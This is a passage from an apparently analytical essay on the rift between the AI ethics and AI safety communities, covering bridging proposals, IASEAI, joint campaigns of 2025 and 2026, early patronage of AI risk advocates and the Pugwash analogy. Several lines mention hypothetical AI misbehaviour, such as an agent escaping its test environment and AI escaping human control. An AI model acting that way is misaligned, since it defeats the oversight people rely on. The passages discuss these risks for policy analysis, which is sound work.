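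In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two communities work together on selected policies and keep their own views about everything else. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, AI ethics researchers might support a law requiring companies to report serious incidents because it could expose discrimination, while AI safety researchers might support it because it could give early warning of loss of control.

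Such an agreement can break down when lawmakers have to settle details such as what counts as a serious incident. Because the two groups have different reasons for agreeing, they might disagree about whether the definition should include a biased rejection, an agent that escapes its test environment, or both.

In July 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Science* published "AI safety on whose terms?", an editorial by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office. They accepted that AI has to be made safe but argued that technical work alone can't achieve it. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Technologists would no longer define safety by themselves, including which risks count, which harms matter and whose values a safe system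 should follow.

Lazar and Nelson were making both a criticism and an offer. Their proposal, unlike Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's, would not have left safety researchers free to define safety as before. A safety researcher could object that a wider group might vote to ignore a real danger, but any democratic decision carries that risk, and experts could still present their evidence.

Later that year, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a sociotechnical way to test AI, which would examine what a model can do, then what happens when people use it, and then its effects on society. The content of these tests is close to what Lazar and Nelson wanted, but the proposal doesn't meet their demand about power if the company still chooses the tests.

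Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh support bridging the fields through work on shared problems, but they think that merging the communities or their worldviews may be neither possible nor desirable, because a forced synthesis could dilute both. Meredith Whittaker's complaint that companies promote their weakest critics is also relevant to bridging, since a company has an obvious interest in elevating researchers who are easy to work with. Kasirzadeh lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations, which doesn't count against her data but would matter to critics of corporate influence.

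### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most direct attempt to bring the two communities together. Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee that began work in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, and the association became a non-profit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian group. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is also an affiliate.

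Margaret Mitchell and Kate Crawford shared a programme with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark at IASEAI's first conference, in Paris in February 2025. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, reports that Mitchell spoke about developing ethical AI, Crawford about its environmental costs and Tegmark about existential dangers. Less than two years earlier, Mitchell had accused Hinton of skipping over discrimination. She now sits on IASEAI's council with Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

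Some of the association's money came from the safety side. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) announced a grant of $1.85 million for general support, and Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) announced another $1.95 million. In 2023 Mitchell had complained that the pause letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. She still joined an association that the institute helps to fund, which is evidence that patronage doesn't always rule out cooperation. She may still distrust the institute and have joined to change the agenda from inside.

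Ethics researchers were probably in the minority at the first conference. An attendee from the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, concluded in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that it had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the pledges at the intergovernmental summit that followed. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second conference in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*, but there is no published count of how many came from each community. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of the divide partly to IASEAI's members, which suggests they thought most of the work of joining the fields remained.

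### Joint campaigns, 2025 and 2026

The proposed federal ban on state AI laws gave both communities a common opponent and a simple demand. In May 2025 Amba Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, testified against the ban in the House of Representatives. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, coordinated a protest letter from more than 140 organisations. The Future of Life Institute and Encode also campaigned against the ban. Encode has ties to both communities. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to oppose algorithmic risk scores in criminal justice, and it later co-sponsored the safety bill SB 1047.

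The ban's opponents didn't have to agree about which AI risks were worst. An ethics group could defend a state's rules on biased hiring software while a safety group defended the state's right to regulate the largest models. Stix and Maas had proposed this kind of agreement. The Senate removed the ban, but the two communities don't deserve most of the credit, because child-safety campaigners and 40 state attorneys general also opposed it. The two communities also did much of their work separately.

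The Statement on Superintelligence made an equally specific demand but appealed less to the AI ethics community. The Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* shows 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

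Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the superintelligence statement, along with Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names none of AI ethics' best-known researchers among the signatories. That doesn't prove they all refused, since the institute was choosing names for publicity. But the statement offered them little, because it treats superintelligence as a real prospect, which many of them doubt, and would not restrict any system already in use. The clearest refusal with published reasons is still from 2023, when Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors rejected the pause letter for much the same faults.

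In March 2026 the institute promoted a broader document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and this time at least one prominent critic signed. One of its 33 principles repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Others would forbid AI monopolies, make developers liable for defects, require labels on AI-generated content and give people rights over their personal data. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for labels and corporate responsibility in 2023. The preamble also criticises "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, a complaint that Gebru and Émile Torres often make about transhumanists.

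Whittaker endorsed the declaration, although she had called existential risk from AI a ghost story. The other signatories include Tegmark and 18 others from the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Holly Elmore of PauseAI. The American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen signed as organisations. Three leaders of Omidyar Network signed as individuals, and Omidyar's philanthropies have funded AI Now. Whittaker gave no reasons on the list, but she could support a ban on superintelligence because of the companies that would own it, without believing that it would escape anyone's control.

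None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions discrimination or bias, the subjects that brought the AI ethics field together. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, and the drafters may have broadened the declaration's appeal by leaving out topics that would divide the left from the right. That explanation is conjecture, but an ethics researcher could reasonably decline to sign a general statement on AI that omits her main concern.

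"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement for employees of the leading AI companies to sign, called on governments and companies to prepare ways to deliberately slow AI development in case that becomes necessary. A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker had all left Google years earlier, so their absence from the list is not evidence of their views on the statement.

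Weidinger did sign, and warned in her comment against "a mindless race" with no assurance that AI would serve the public interest. Several less prominent signatories raised concerns familiar to ethics researchers. One Meta employee listed discrimination and invasions of privacy alongside loss of control. An Anthropic employee wrote that the risks to jobs, democracy and the environment were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments, and an OpenAI employee who called his endorsement conflicted said he firmly opposed regulatory capture. But Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, which would make a critic who thinks AI companies want to write their own rules suspicious.

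### What made cooperation easier?

| Attempt | Main money or organiser | Specific demand? | Common opponent? | Ethics participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Charitable trust | No | No | Few at first, more later |
| Partnership on AI | Companies | No | No | Civil liberties groups, Venkatasubramanian |
| AIES | Professional societies | No | No | Most of the authors |
| IASEAI | Partly the Future of Life Institute | Partly | Partly | Mitchell, Crawford |
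| Campaign against pre-emption | Each group's own funders | Yes | Yes | AI Now |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes | None among the publicised names |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Promoted by the Future of Life Institute | No | Yes | Whittaker |
| Pacing the Frontier | Company employees | Yes | No | Weidinger |

Funding from a neutral source helped CFI support both safety and ethics research for years. But Mitchell and Whittaker both joined efforts in which the Future of Life Institute was prominent, even though it has taken money from Musk and Buterin. They would probably not have taken part if billionaire funding were the main obstacle to cooperation.

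A specific demand helped in the fight over pre-emption because people could support it without agreeing on anything else. But specificity can't be the whole explanation, since the Statement on Superintelligence was far more specific than the declaration and seems to have attracted fewer critics of AI safety. Having a common opponent explains the successes better, but the statement was also aimed at AI companies.

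Unlike the statement, the declaration and the pre-emption campaign also included things that ethics researchers already wanted, such as liability for companies and the survival of state laws. This supports the view that much of the hostility comes from disagreement about substance, as well as Lazar and Nelson's view that cooperation would depend on who set the terms. However, these are only a few cases, and some people may have joined for personal reasons that they never published.

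Cooperation grew as powerful people turned against AI safety. The campaign against pre-emption, the statement and the declaration all came after Marc Andreessen's attacks in 2023, and the declaration also followed David Sacks's accusations against Anthropic. But Russell's committee started work on IASEAI a year before the House voted for pre-emption, and public anger at AI companies was also growing during this period. The threat from Washington probably brought groups together over state laws, but any claim that it also explains IASEAI or the declaration is conjecture.

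Joining a campaign also doesn't show that a critic thinks better of AI safety's donors. Whittaker and Mitchell have changed whom they will work with, but a change of opinion is harder to observe. Gebru has shown no public sign of either change.

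## Did the first advocates have a realistic alternative to rich technologists?

In the early 2000s, the first advocates of AI risk probably couldn't have worked on it full time without money from rich technologists. Universities were partly open to them by 2009, and so was human rights campaigning by 2013, but only for narrower claims than the one they cared about most. They had more choice about whom they associated with and how they treated other researchers.

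### What the advocates had to work with

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 and had no degree when he founded the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, in 2000. His co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, had made money from an internet business, so the institute relied on technology money from the start. Its original purpose was to hasten superintelligence, but over the next few years Yudkowsky concluded that a badly designed one would probably kill everyone. He had found many of his early supporters on transhumanist mailing lists. He therefore changed his mind as an enthusiast among friends, some of whom had money, and not as an outside critic who compared several kinds of sponsor and picked Silicon Valley.

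Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was still tiny when Peter Thiel began to support it in 2006. Nick Bostrom was better placed, with a doctorate and a post at Oxford, but even he needed James Martin's money to open an institute. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both promoting the idea that machines could surpass people, which most AI researchers had professional reasons to avoid. Their field had lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after promising too much, and this idea sounded like another such promise.

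### Academic AI and public grants

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI, and to consider whether policies should constrain what autonomous systems do. The panel's 25 members corresponded for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their own work.

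*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panel's members were sceptical overall about large-scale loss of control and equally sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. One of the panel's three groups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term problems. The chairs also saw little likeness to the biologists' situation in 1975, because the biologists had faced rapid, urgent developments, while AI researchers openly called their own field's pace somewhat disappointing.

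But the panel was open to some of what is now AI safety. Members agreed that it was valuable to research how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, so that fewer of them do something unexpected. Some wanted technical work on how likely an intelligence explosion was and what forms it might take. The other two groups discussed machines that explain their reasoning, smooth handovers to human control, criminal misuse, and who should pay when an autonomous system causes damage. A computer scientist who proposed to study verification could have expected a hearing from these people, unlike someone who told them that superintelligence would kill everyone.

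In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later, mainly because machine perception had started to work. If he is right, better manners or more respectable donors would probably not have persuaded many AI researchers in 2009, because it took progress in the technology to change their minds.

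There were other signs that academia was somewhat open to this work. The 2010 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Yudkowsky's proposals for "friendly" AI. In the mid-2000s the National Science Foundation supported Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's research on machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into computers. The US Army paid Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, to design software that would keep armed robots within the laws of war. The Andersons and Arkin were professors with a defined problem to solve. Yudkowsky would have needed years to get a degree and a university post before he could lead such a grant, but the institute could have recruited people who already had them.

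*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the Stanford study of that name back to the panel. Horvitz and his wife endowed the study, so a technologist paid for the academic route too, though AI researchers had already elected him their president.

### Established foundations

Nobody has published a list of the foundations that early AI risk advocates approached, so it isn't clear whether foundations refused them or seldom heard from them. The history of bioethics suggests what foundations would fund. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the second, which had 20 full-time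 scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

The money had a large effect. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics, and the bioethicists had written the textbooks. Old foundations were evidently willing to pay outsiders to take over a subject from a powerful profession, though many doctors still resented the outsiders.

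But bioethicists had advantages that AI risk advocates lacked. Heart transplants and the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated, had already raised questions that the public wanted answered. Most doctors didn't want to spend time on them, so theologians and philosophers had little competition. AI had no comparable scandal in 2005. A foundation officer who asked leading AI researchers about extinction then would probably have heard what the AAAI panel later concluded.

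In 2012 even a sympathetic evaluator, Holden Karnofsky, advised donors not to give to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky was running GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had co-founded. In "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", he wrote that he found the institute's arguments weak, noted that few impressive people endorsed it, and said its staff overrated their own rationality. He was advising donors, not deciding on a grant application, but he already took unusual causes seriously and later led the field's largest funder. Program officers at Ford or MacArthur would probably have been harder to convince.

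By the end of the period, applicants with university posts had gained a realistic alternative to rich technologists. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust agreed to fund the Cambridge centre, whose wide range of subjects made it easier for a general-purpose charity to support than work on extinction alone. Any claim that a traditional foundation would have funded such work in 2005 is conjecture.

### Public campaigning

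In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves out of control. He also feared that small groups could misuse them, because making them required knowledge more than rare materials. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. He had also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject as an extension of its work with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed nuclear weapons.

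Joy's essay was widely read, which shows that the public would listen to such a warning from a famous engineer, but no lasting mass movement on AI followed. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, replied that Joy had overlooked how society would shape the machines. AI ethics researchers later made much the same complaint about AI safety. Following Joy would not have ended the advocates' reliance on rich technologists, since he was one. It would also have meant campaigning to give up a technology that Yudkowsky still wanted someone to build safely.

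Small donors were another possibility. Muehlhauser found that the environmental and animal advocacy movements grew mainly through large networks of small donors, even though much of their work brought those donors no material benefit. But supporters of those movements could see a polluted river or a photograph of a caged hen, while AI risk advocates in 2005 could only offer an argument about a machine that nobody knew how to build.

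The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots offered a more practical model. Human Rights Watch and other campaign groups launched it in April 2013 to seek a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Some of its organisers had worked on the treaty that banned landmines. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, had co-founded an academic committee on robot weapons in 2009, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had criticised AI since the 1980s, later joined it. In May 2014 governments met in Geneva to discuss such weapons.

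By then, people who worried about machines making fatal decisions could clearly work with human rights groups and critics of AI. The campaign got attention partly because it asked for something specific and people could support it without believing in AGI. The Future of Life Institute took up the issue in July 2015 with an open letter against autonomous weapons that thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed. Advocates could have joined two years earlier, though a ban on such weapons would have done little about an AI that escaped from a laboratory.

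Publicity also carried risks for a field with few technical results. Muehlhauser gives the examples of cryonics, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both courted the public before doing much science, and disparaged researchers in neighbouring fields. Those researchers resented the attention the advocates received and wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. According to one cryonicist, who may be biased, specialists in freezing living tissue changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists out. The US government's nanotechnology programme largely excluded Drexler and funded more feasible chemistry.

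Muehlhauser is very unsure whether these quarrels slowed either field, because the technologies might not work. He chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research, which he knew well from running MIRI from 2011 to 2015. His account suggests that an early publicity campaign could have made academics more hostile, whoever paid for it.

### Technology critics and ethicists

The nearest potential allies were the machine ethicists, who, like Yudkowsky, wanted machines to act on acceptable values. They were also outsiders. Wallach and Allen (2009) observed in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that no member of their community attended the Asilomar meeting, although one of its three groups dealt with ethics and law. The advocates did pursue this connection, and Muehlhauser co-wrote a chapter on the singularity and machine ethics in 2012. But machine ethics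 was a small field that could provide ideas and academic credibility more easily than salaries.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which computer scientists founded in the early 1980s, might have suited the first advocates better. It argued that nobody could trust the untested software in President Reagan's missile defence plan, and it also campaigned for privacy. It therefore combined fear of a catastrophic computer failure with concern for civil liberties, roughly the coalition that AI safety never had. But the group was in decline by the 2000s and dissolved in 2013.

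Some scholars were already studying discrimination by computers. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems" in 1996. But AI ethics wasn't yet an organised field. For most of the period, an AI risk advocate could have befriended individual scholars, but FAccT and AI Now didn't exist.

The environmentalist Bill McKibben took advanced technology as seriously as the advocates did. His 2003 book *Enough* urged people to reject genetic enhancement and thinking machines. He spoke at the Singularity Institute's first summit in 2006, so the advocates were willing to hear from a critic, but his aims were incompatible with theirs, and a different donor would not have changed that. McKibben wanted humanity to stay as it was, while Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

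Bostrom and Yudkowsky also saw the connection with discrimination surprisingly early. Their chapter "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", published in a Cambridge handbook in 2014, opens with a bank whose software approves fewer and fewer Black mortgage applicants, even though it isn't given the applicants' race. They argued that such software should be open to inspection, predictable and hard to manipulate, and that someone should be responsible for its mistakes. This could have started a joint research agenda with scholars like Friedman and Nissenbaum, but MIRI concentrated on the mathematics of superintelligent agents. Its small staff couldn't cover everything, but they chose to leave this subject out, and nothing suggests that a donor demanded it.

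### The advocates' own reasons

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. He considered strategies that need everybody to cooperate unworkable, because a single defector could ruin them. He thought strategies that need a majority of voters, legislators or countries sometimes worked, but only after decades of building a movement, and he warned that histories tend to cover the few movements that succeeded. The remaining strategies need only enough talent, determination and money concentrated on a specific task.

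If a small team could create the first superintelligence, a small team might also be able to make it safe. Such a team needed a few rich donors much more than it needed popularity among other researchers. The reasoning is coherent, but it depends heavily on the assumption that one group could get far ahead of everyone else. The reasoning was also convenient for Yudkowsky, who already had rich supporters and no large following. His writings don't show whether he accepted the donors because of his theory or found the theory more persuasive because of the donors.

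Muehlhauser later accepted much of Karnofsky's criticism of how the institute was run. In late 2012 the institute sold its annual summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training company, and then put technical research ahead of publicity. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had been too slow to see the importance of AI risk and the strengths of the effective altruism community.

Yudkowsky came to blame Musk, one of the movement's richest allies, for making the danger worse. In 2021 he wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the harm of launching OpenAI. Two years later, Jaan Tallinn was similarly disappointed with the companies he had backed. Both men regretted how their allies' money had affected the race to build AI, but neither was saying that rich patrons had lost AI safety the goodwill of ethics researchers.

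### The Pugwash scientists and their millionaire

Other causes have taken a rich patron early, as the Pugwash conferences did. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto against nuclear war, signed by Albert Einstein and other eminent scientists, and called for an international meeting. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, recounts that Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist with interests in coal, steel and railways, offered within days to pay for the meeting if it took place at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Russell's group turned down both Eaton and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the meeting in Monte Carlo. They hoped to find sponsors without conditions and meet in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 made travel too uncertain, and they went back to Eaton.

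Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat were cautious about Eaton from the beginning. In a letter published as *There are many advantages in holding the meeting in Canada*, Rotblat told Russell that he was a little worried about Eaton's ideas for publicity, and proposed that Eaton leave publicity to the delegates. Sachse writes that the two also insisted on keeping the conference separate from Eaton's other activities.

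Eaton didn't keep to this for long. He praised the Soviet Union, compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television and described the conferences as part of his own peace campaign. Newspapers treated the scientists as his guests and followers. He never set their agenda, but his office ran the meetings, typed and distributed the proceedings and sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists, so he was hard to replace. The 1959 conference in Austria, held without his staff, went badly.

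Eaton's patronage damaged the scientists' standing in the United States. The Ford Foundation refused them money, partly because they seemed too political and partly because it assumed Eaton was already paying. In 1960 three American organisers announced that he would no longer sponsor the conferences and could attend only as a guest. A Senate subcommittee still devoted 12 pages to him in a hostile report the next year. It is harder to say how much of the suspicion was his fault, because many Americans distrusted any friendly meeting with Soviet scientists, and the British government also suspected that the conferences were a communist front.

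The damage didn't last. Advisers to President Kennedy attended later meetings, which served as an informal channel during the negotiations that led to the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, cautions that the meetings' influence on governments is uncertain because they were private and so are difficult to research. Independence also left Pugwash short of money. The effective altruist reference article *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* describes repeated financial trouble after the break and quotes Rotblat as saying that the organisation ran "on a shoestring".

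Sachse concludes that the Pugwash conferences would not have happened without Eaton. That may be too strong, since Austrian public money made the third one possible in 1958. Eaton gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that about a dozen donors raised for the Americans' travel to that meeting. Famous scientists could find other sponsors within a year or so. Yudkowsky had no such reputation, so a public break with Thiel in 2007 would have been far more dangerous for his institute. Several of AI safety's patrons also invested in the technology they feared, a conflict of interest that Eaton's critics didn't need to raise. Karnofsky (2019), an AI safety funder, singled out Pugwash in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* as relevant to reducing catastrophic risks.

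American conservatives who wanted to change the law also had trouble with their early patrons. Muehlhauser relates that their first public-interest law firms relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government intervention suited them. In a 1980 report, Michael Horowitz warned that dependence on business was making the movement less coherent and undermining its claim to the moral high ground. Conservative foundations moved their money to groups that followed his advice, and the movement became much more successful. The donors were still rich and still had political aims, but they now supported groups with weaker ties to business.

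### What they could have refused

The early advocates could have taken the same money and behaved differently. Thiel's gifts didn't require them to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, hold summits for futurists or argue on their own forums instead of in journals. They were also free to cite Friedman and Nissenbaum. Bostrom's career shows that a person could worry about superintelligence and still publish academic work.

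Later safety researchers kept some of the same habits when money was much less scarce. Transformer reports that David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. He heard three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger was writing in 2023, so his account is only indirect evidence about the founders. But none of these reasons involves a donor's conditions, which suggests that researchers were insular partly by preference.

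Changing those habits might still have cost the advocates money. Tallinn became a donor after a long conversation with Yudkowsky, whose confident, unacademic style put off many professors but appealed to programmers. The summits also attracted people with money and ambition. DeepMind's founders approached Thiel around the 2010 summit, and he became one of their first investors. A more conventional institute might have had warmer relations with universities but fewer rich supporters, and in 2006 that loss of support might have closed it.

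That excuse weakened as the field grew. By 2015 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had sold widely, Stuart Russell was publicly warning about loss of control, and donors were competing to help. The advocates could then have asked donors to accept critics on grant panels, or to keep their AI investments separate from their charity. Rotblat and Bertrand Russell had tried to set terms for Eaton before the first conference, when they badly needed his money. Their terms didn't hold, but because they had claimed independence from the start, they could publicly insist on it three years later.

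## How much of the rift could a different early coalition have prevented?

A different early coalition could probably have prevented some of the contempt between the two communities, and much of the suspicion that AI safety works for the industry. It couldn't have settled whether machines are likely to escape control, and it would have done little about the competition for influence after ChatGPT. These are editorial judgements that nobody can test, and published retrospectives don't estimate the size of the effect.

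### When an alliance was possible

AI safety had few people in AI ethics to ally with before 2014. In mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a data scientist who left her job in 2011 to study the harms of statistical models recalled that she knew of nobody else thinking about them. She wrote this just after Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the first workshop on the subject, FAT/ML, in Montreal on 12 December 2014. The workshop's abstract, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, discussed a White House report from that year warning that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it.

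Some of the workshop's talks would have been relevant to a safety researcher. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll described an encrypted record that would let outsiders check whether an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone. Mathbabe noted that such a record can't show that the algorithm itself is fair. But proving that a system did what its operators claim is also a safety problem.

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes fairness research as having grown from a trickle of papers each year to a major subfield, with academic interest surging in the previous two years. The first FAT* conference, now ACM FAccT, met at New York University in February 2018. The organizers had accepted 17 papers and expected more than 450 people.

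The real choices therefore fall mainly between 2014 and 2021. Before 2015 the advocates had fewer options. By the end of 2021 AI safety's donors had invested in Anthropic and Gebru had opened DAIR, so both sides had institutions and reputations to defend.

Even in 2014, a coalition could not have won over everybody, since Gebru, for example, already disliked effective altruism. At best, it could have reached people who had not made up their minds. But a handful of critics made most of the public attacks, so one or two early friendships might have changed a great deal. This is another reason to distrust any confident estimate.

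### Universities first, with little billionaire money

If AI safety had grown from 2014 through professorships, doctoral students and public grants, with very little money from rich technologists, several causes of hostility would have been absent. There would have been no dominant donor, no FTX money to return, and less of the overlap between jobs, grants and housing that made complaints so hard to pursue. Safety researchers would also have had to publish where other academics do, and two or three papers on loss of control would have been hard to ignore at a conference with 17 papers.

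Much of the hostility would have survived a different early coalition. Geoffrey Hinton took no money from AI safety's donors, yet he received some of the harshest criticism. Universities had a shortage of women and took company sponsorship too, so a coalition built around them could have drawn similar objections. Rich technologists might also have become involved without being recruited. Nick Bostrom was an Oxford professor when he wrote *Superintelligence*, which Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI.

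This history also has the largest drawback. In 2023, only about an eighth to two-fifths of AI safety spending came from sources other than technology fortunes and AI companies, depending on how one counts university research. That share is a crude guide to how large the field would have been without their money, because universities might have found other sponsors. Still, a field of roughly that size would have had far fewer people ready to test models when ChatGPT appeared. It might also have helped the leading laboratories less, which anyone who thinks safety money sped up the race would count as a gain.

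### The same donors, with ethics scholars sharing control

In another possible coalition, the same donors would have given ethics scholars large grants from 2015 onward, along with votes on what the safety grants paid for. The votes are important because donors who gave money without sharing decisions would still have decided which problems counted.

Funders had enough money to build a different coalition. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 would have started eight institutes the size of DAIR. Researchers were scarcer than money, so in the first years most of the funding would have had to go to doctoral places and university posts.

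The obvious subject for joint work was whose values an AI system should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both fields have since developed ways to learn what people value. Safety researchers infer goals from people's choices and behaviour, while ethics researchers try to draw out the views of different groups. An ethics scholar with a vote in 2017 could have asked whose preferences reinforcement learning from human feedback would capture, years before companies built products on it.

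Other research would have looked much the same. None of the 59 papers that try to bridge the fields or the 32 confrontational ones deals with robustness to attacks, though a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Researchers don't seem to quarrel about that work or collaborate on it.

Sharing control with ethics researchers would have addressed much of their complaint that a small group chose which risks mattered, and some of their complaint about unequal funding. It would not have changed where the money came from. Ethics scholars with FTX grants would have shared the embarrassment when FTX collapsed in 2022, and perhaps had to return the money.

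AI safety might also have lost its purpose in a broader coalition. The commentator Anton Leicht argues in Transformer that a movement that takes on everyone's concerns will eventually drop existential risk. He was talking about a popular campaign in 2026, but the same could happen on a grant panel. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will act on AI anyway and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the law. Both can cite a poll that puts existential risk last among the public's worries about AI, Leicht as evidence that a broad coalition would sacrifice that concern first and McCoy as evidence that AI safety badly needs allies.

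Grants on this scale might also have looked like an attempt to buy off critics, as Meredith Whittaker later accused technology companies of doing. The first FAT* conference took money from Google and Facebook Research, according to ACM FAccT. People in the field kept criticising both companies, so the funding evidently did not silence them or win their trust.

Donors could have reduced the suspicion by giving up control permanently. A $30 million endowment that pays out 5% a year provides $1.5 million, and its scholars never have to ask for a renewal. Some scholars would still have refused the money, and colleagues might have seen those who accepted it as co-opted, which would have moved part of the rift inside AI ethics. But Margaret Mitchell's later seat on IASEAI's council suggests that at least one leading critic would work with an organisation that took a safety funder's money when she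 had a say in how it ran.

### The same research, further from the companies

In the third alternative, the research is the same and donors give as much, but Open Philanthropy makes no grant to OpenAI, donors don't invest in Anthropic, and career advisers stop sending newcomers to the AI labs. When Google ends Gebru's employment in December 2020, the leading safety organisations publicly take her side.

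*We are fighting a shared battle* argues for this kind of alliance on the grounds that AI companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, impose their risks on everyone without consent, so people in both fields have the same opponent whichever danger worries them more. Daniel Filan of METR, quoted in Transformer, compares AI safety's position to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

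Distance from AI companies would have done more than either of the other changes to weaken the charge that AI safety serves the industry. It need not have reduced the money available for research at non-profits and universities. The main losses would have been the early backing for Anthropic and access to the most advanced models and the people who decide how to build them. Supporting Gebru would have required almost no sacrifice, and it might have spared the movement some of the resentment that Hinton's silence caused, although he wasn't part of the movement.

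The safety movement probably would not have agreed to such a coalition. Häggström recalls that talk of slowing AI down was close to taboo among safety researchers until around 2022, because they were afraid of looking like Luddites. Many also kept quiet on purpose because, according to Transformer, they feared that public attention would set off a race to superintelligence. OpenAI's founding partly confirmed that fear.

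Distance from technology billionaires wouldn't have satisfied every critic. According to Häggström, Émile Torres argues that even people who want a slowdown can't be trusted, because they would rejoin the AI race as soon as they thought alignment was solved. Distance also wouldn't have changed who belonged to the movement. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office to demand a halt to the race, and Transformer reports that they were mostly men and nearly all white.

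Of the three changes, keeping more distance from the companies would probably have prevented the most hostility relative to its drawbacks. Building the field in universities first would have removed more of the patronage but left the field much smaller, and sharing control with ethics scholars depended on their accepting the offer.

### Would they have fought over policy anyway?

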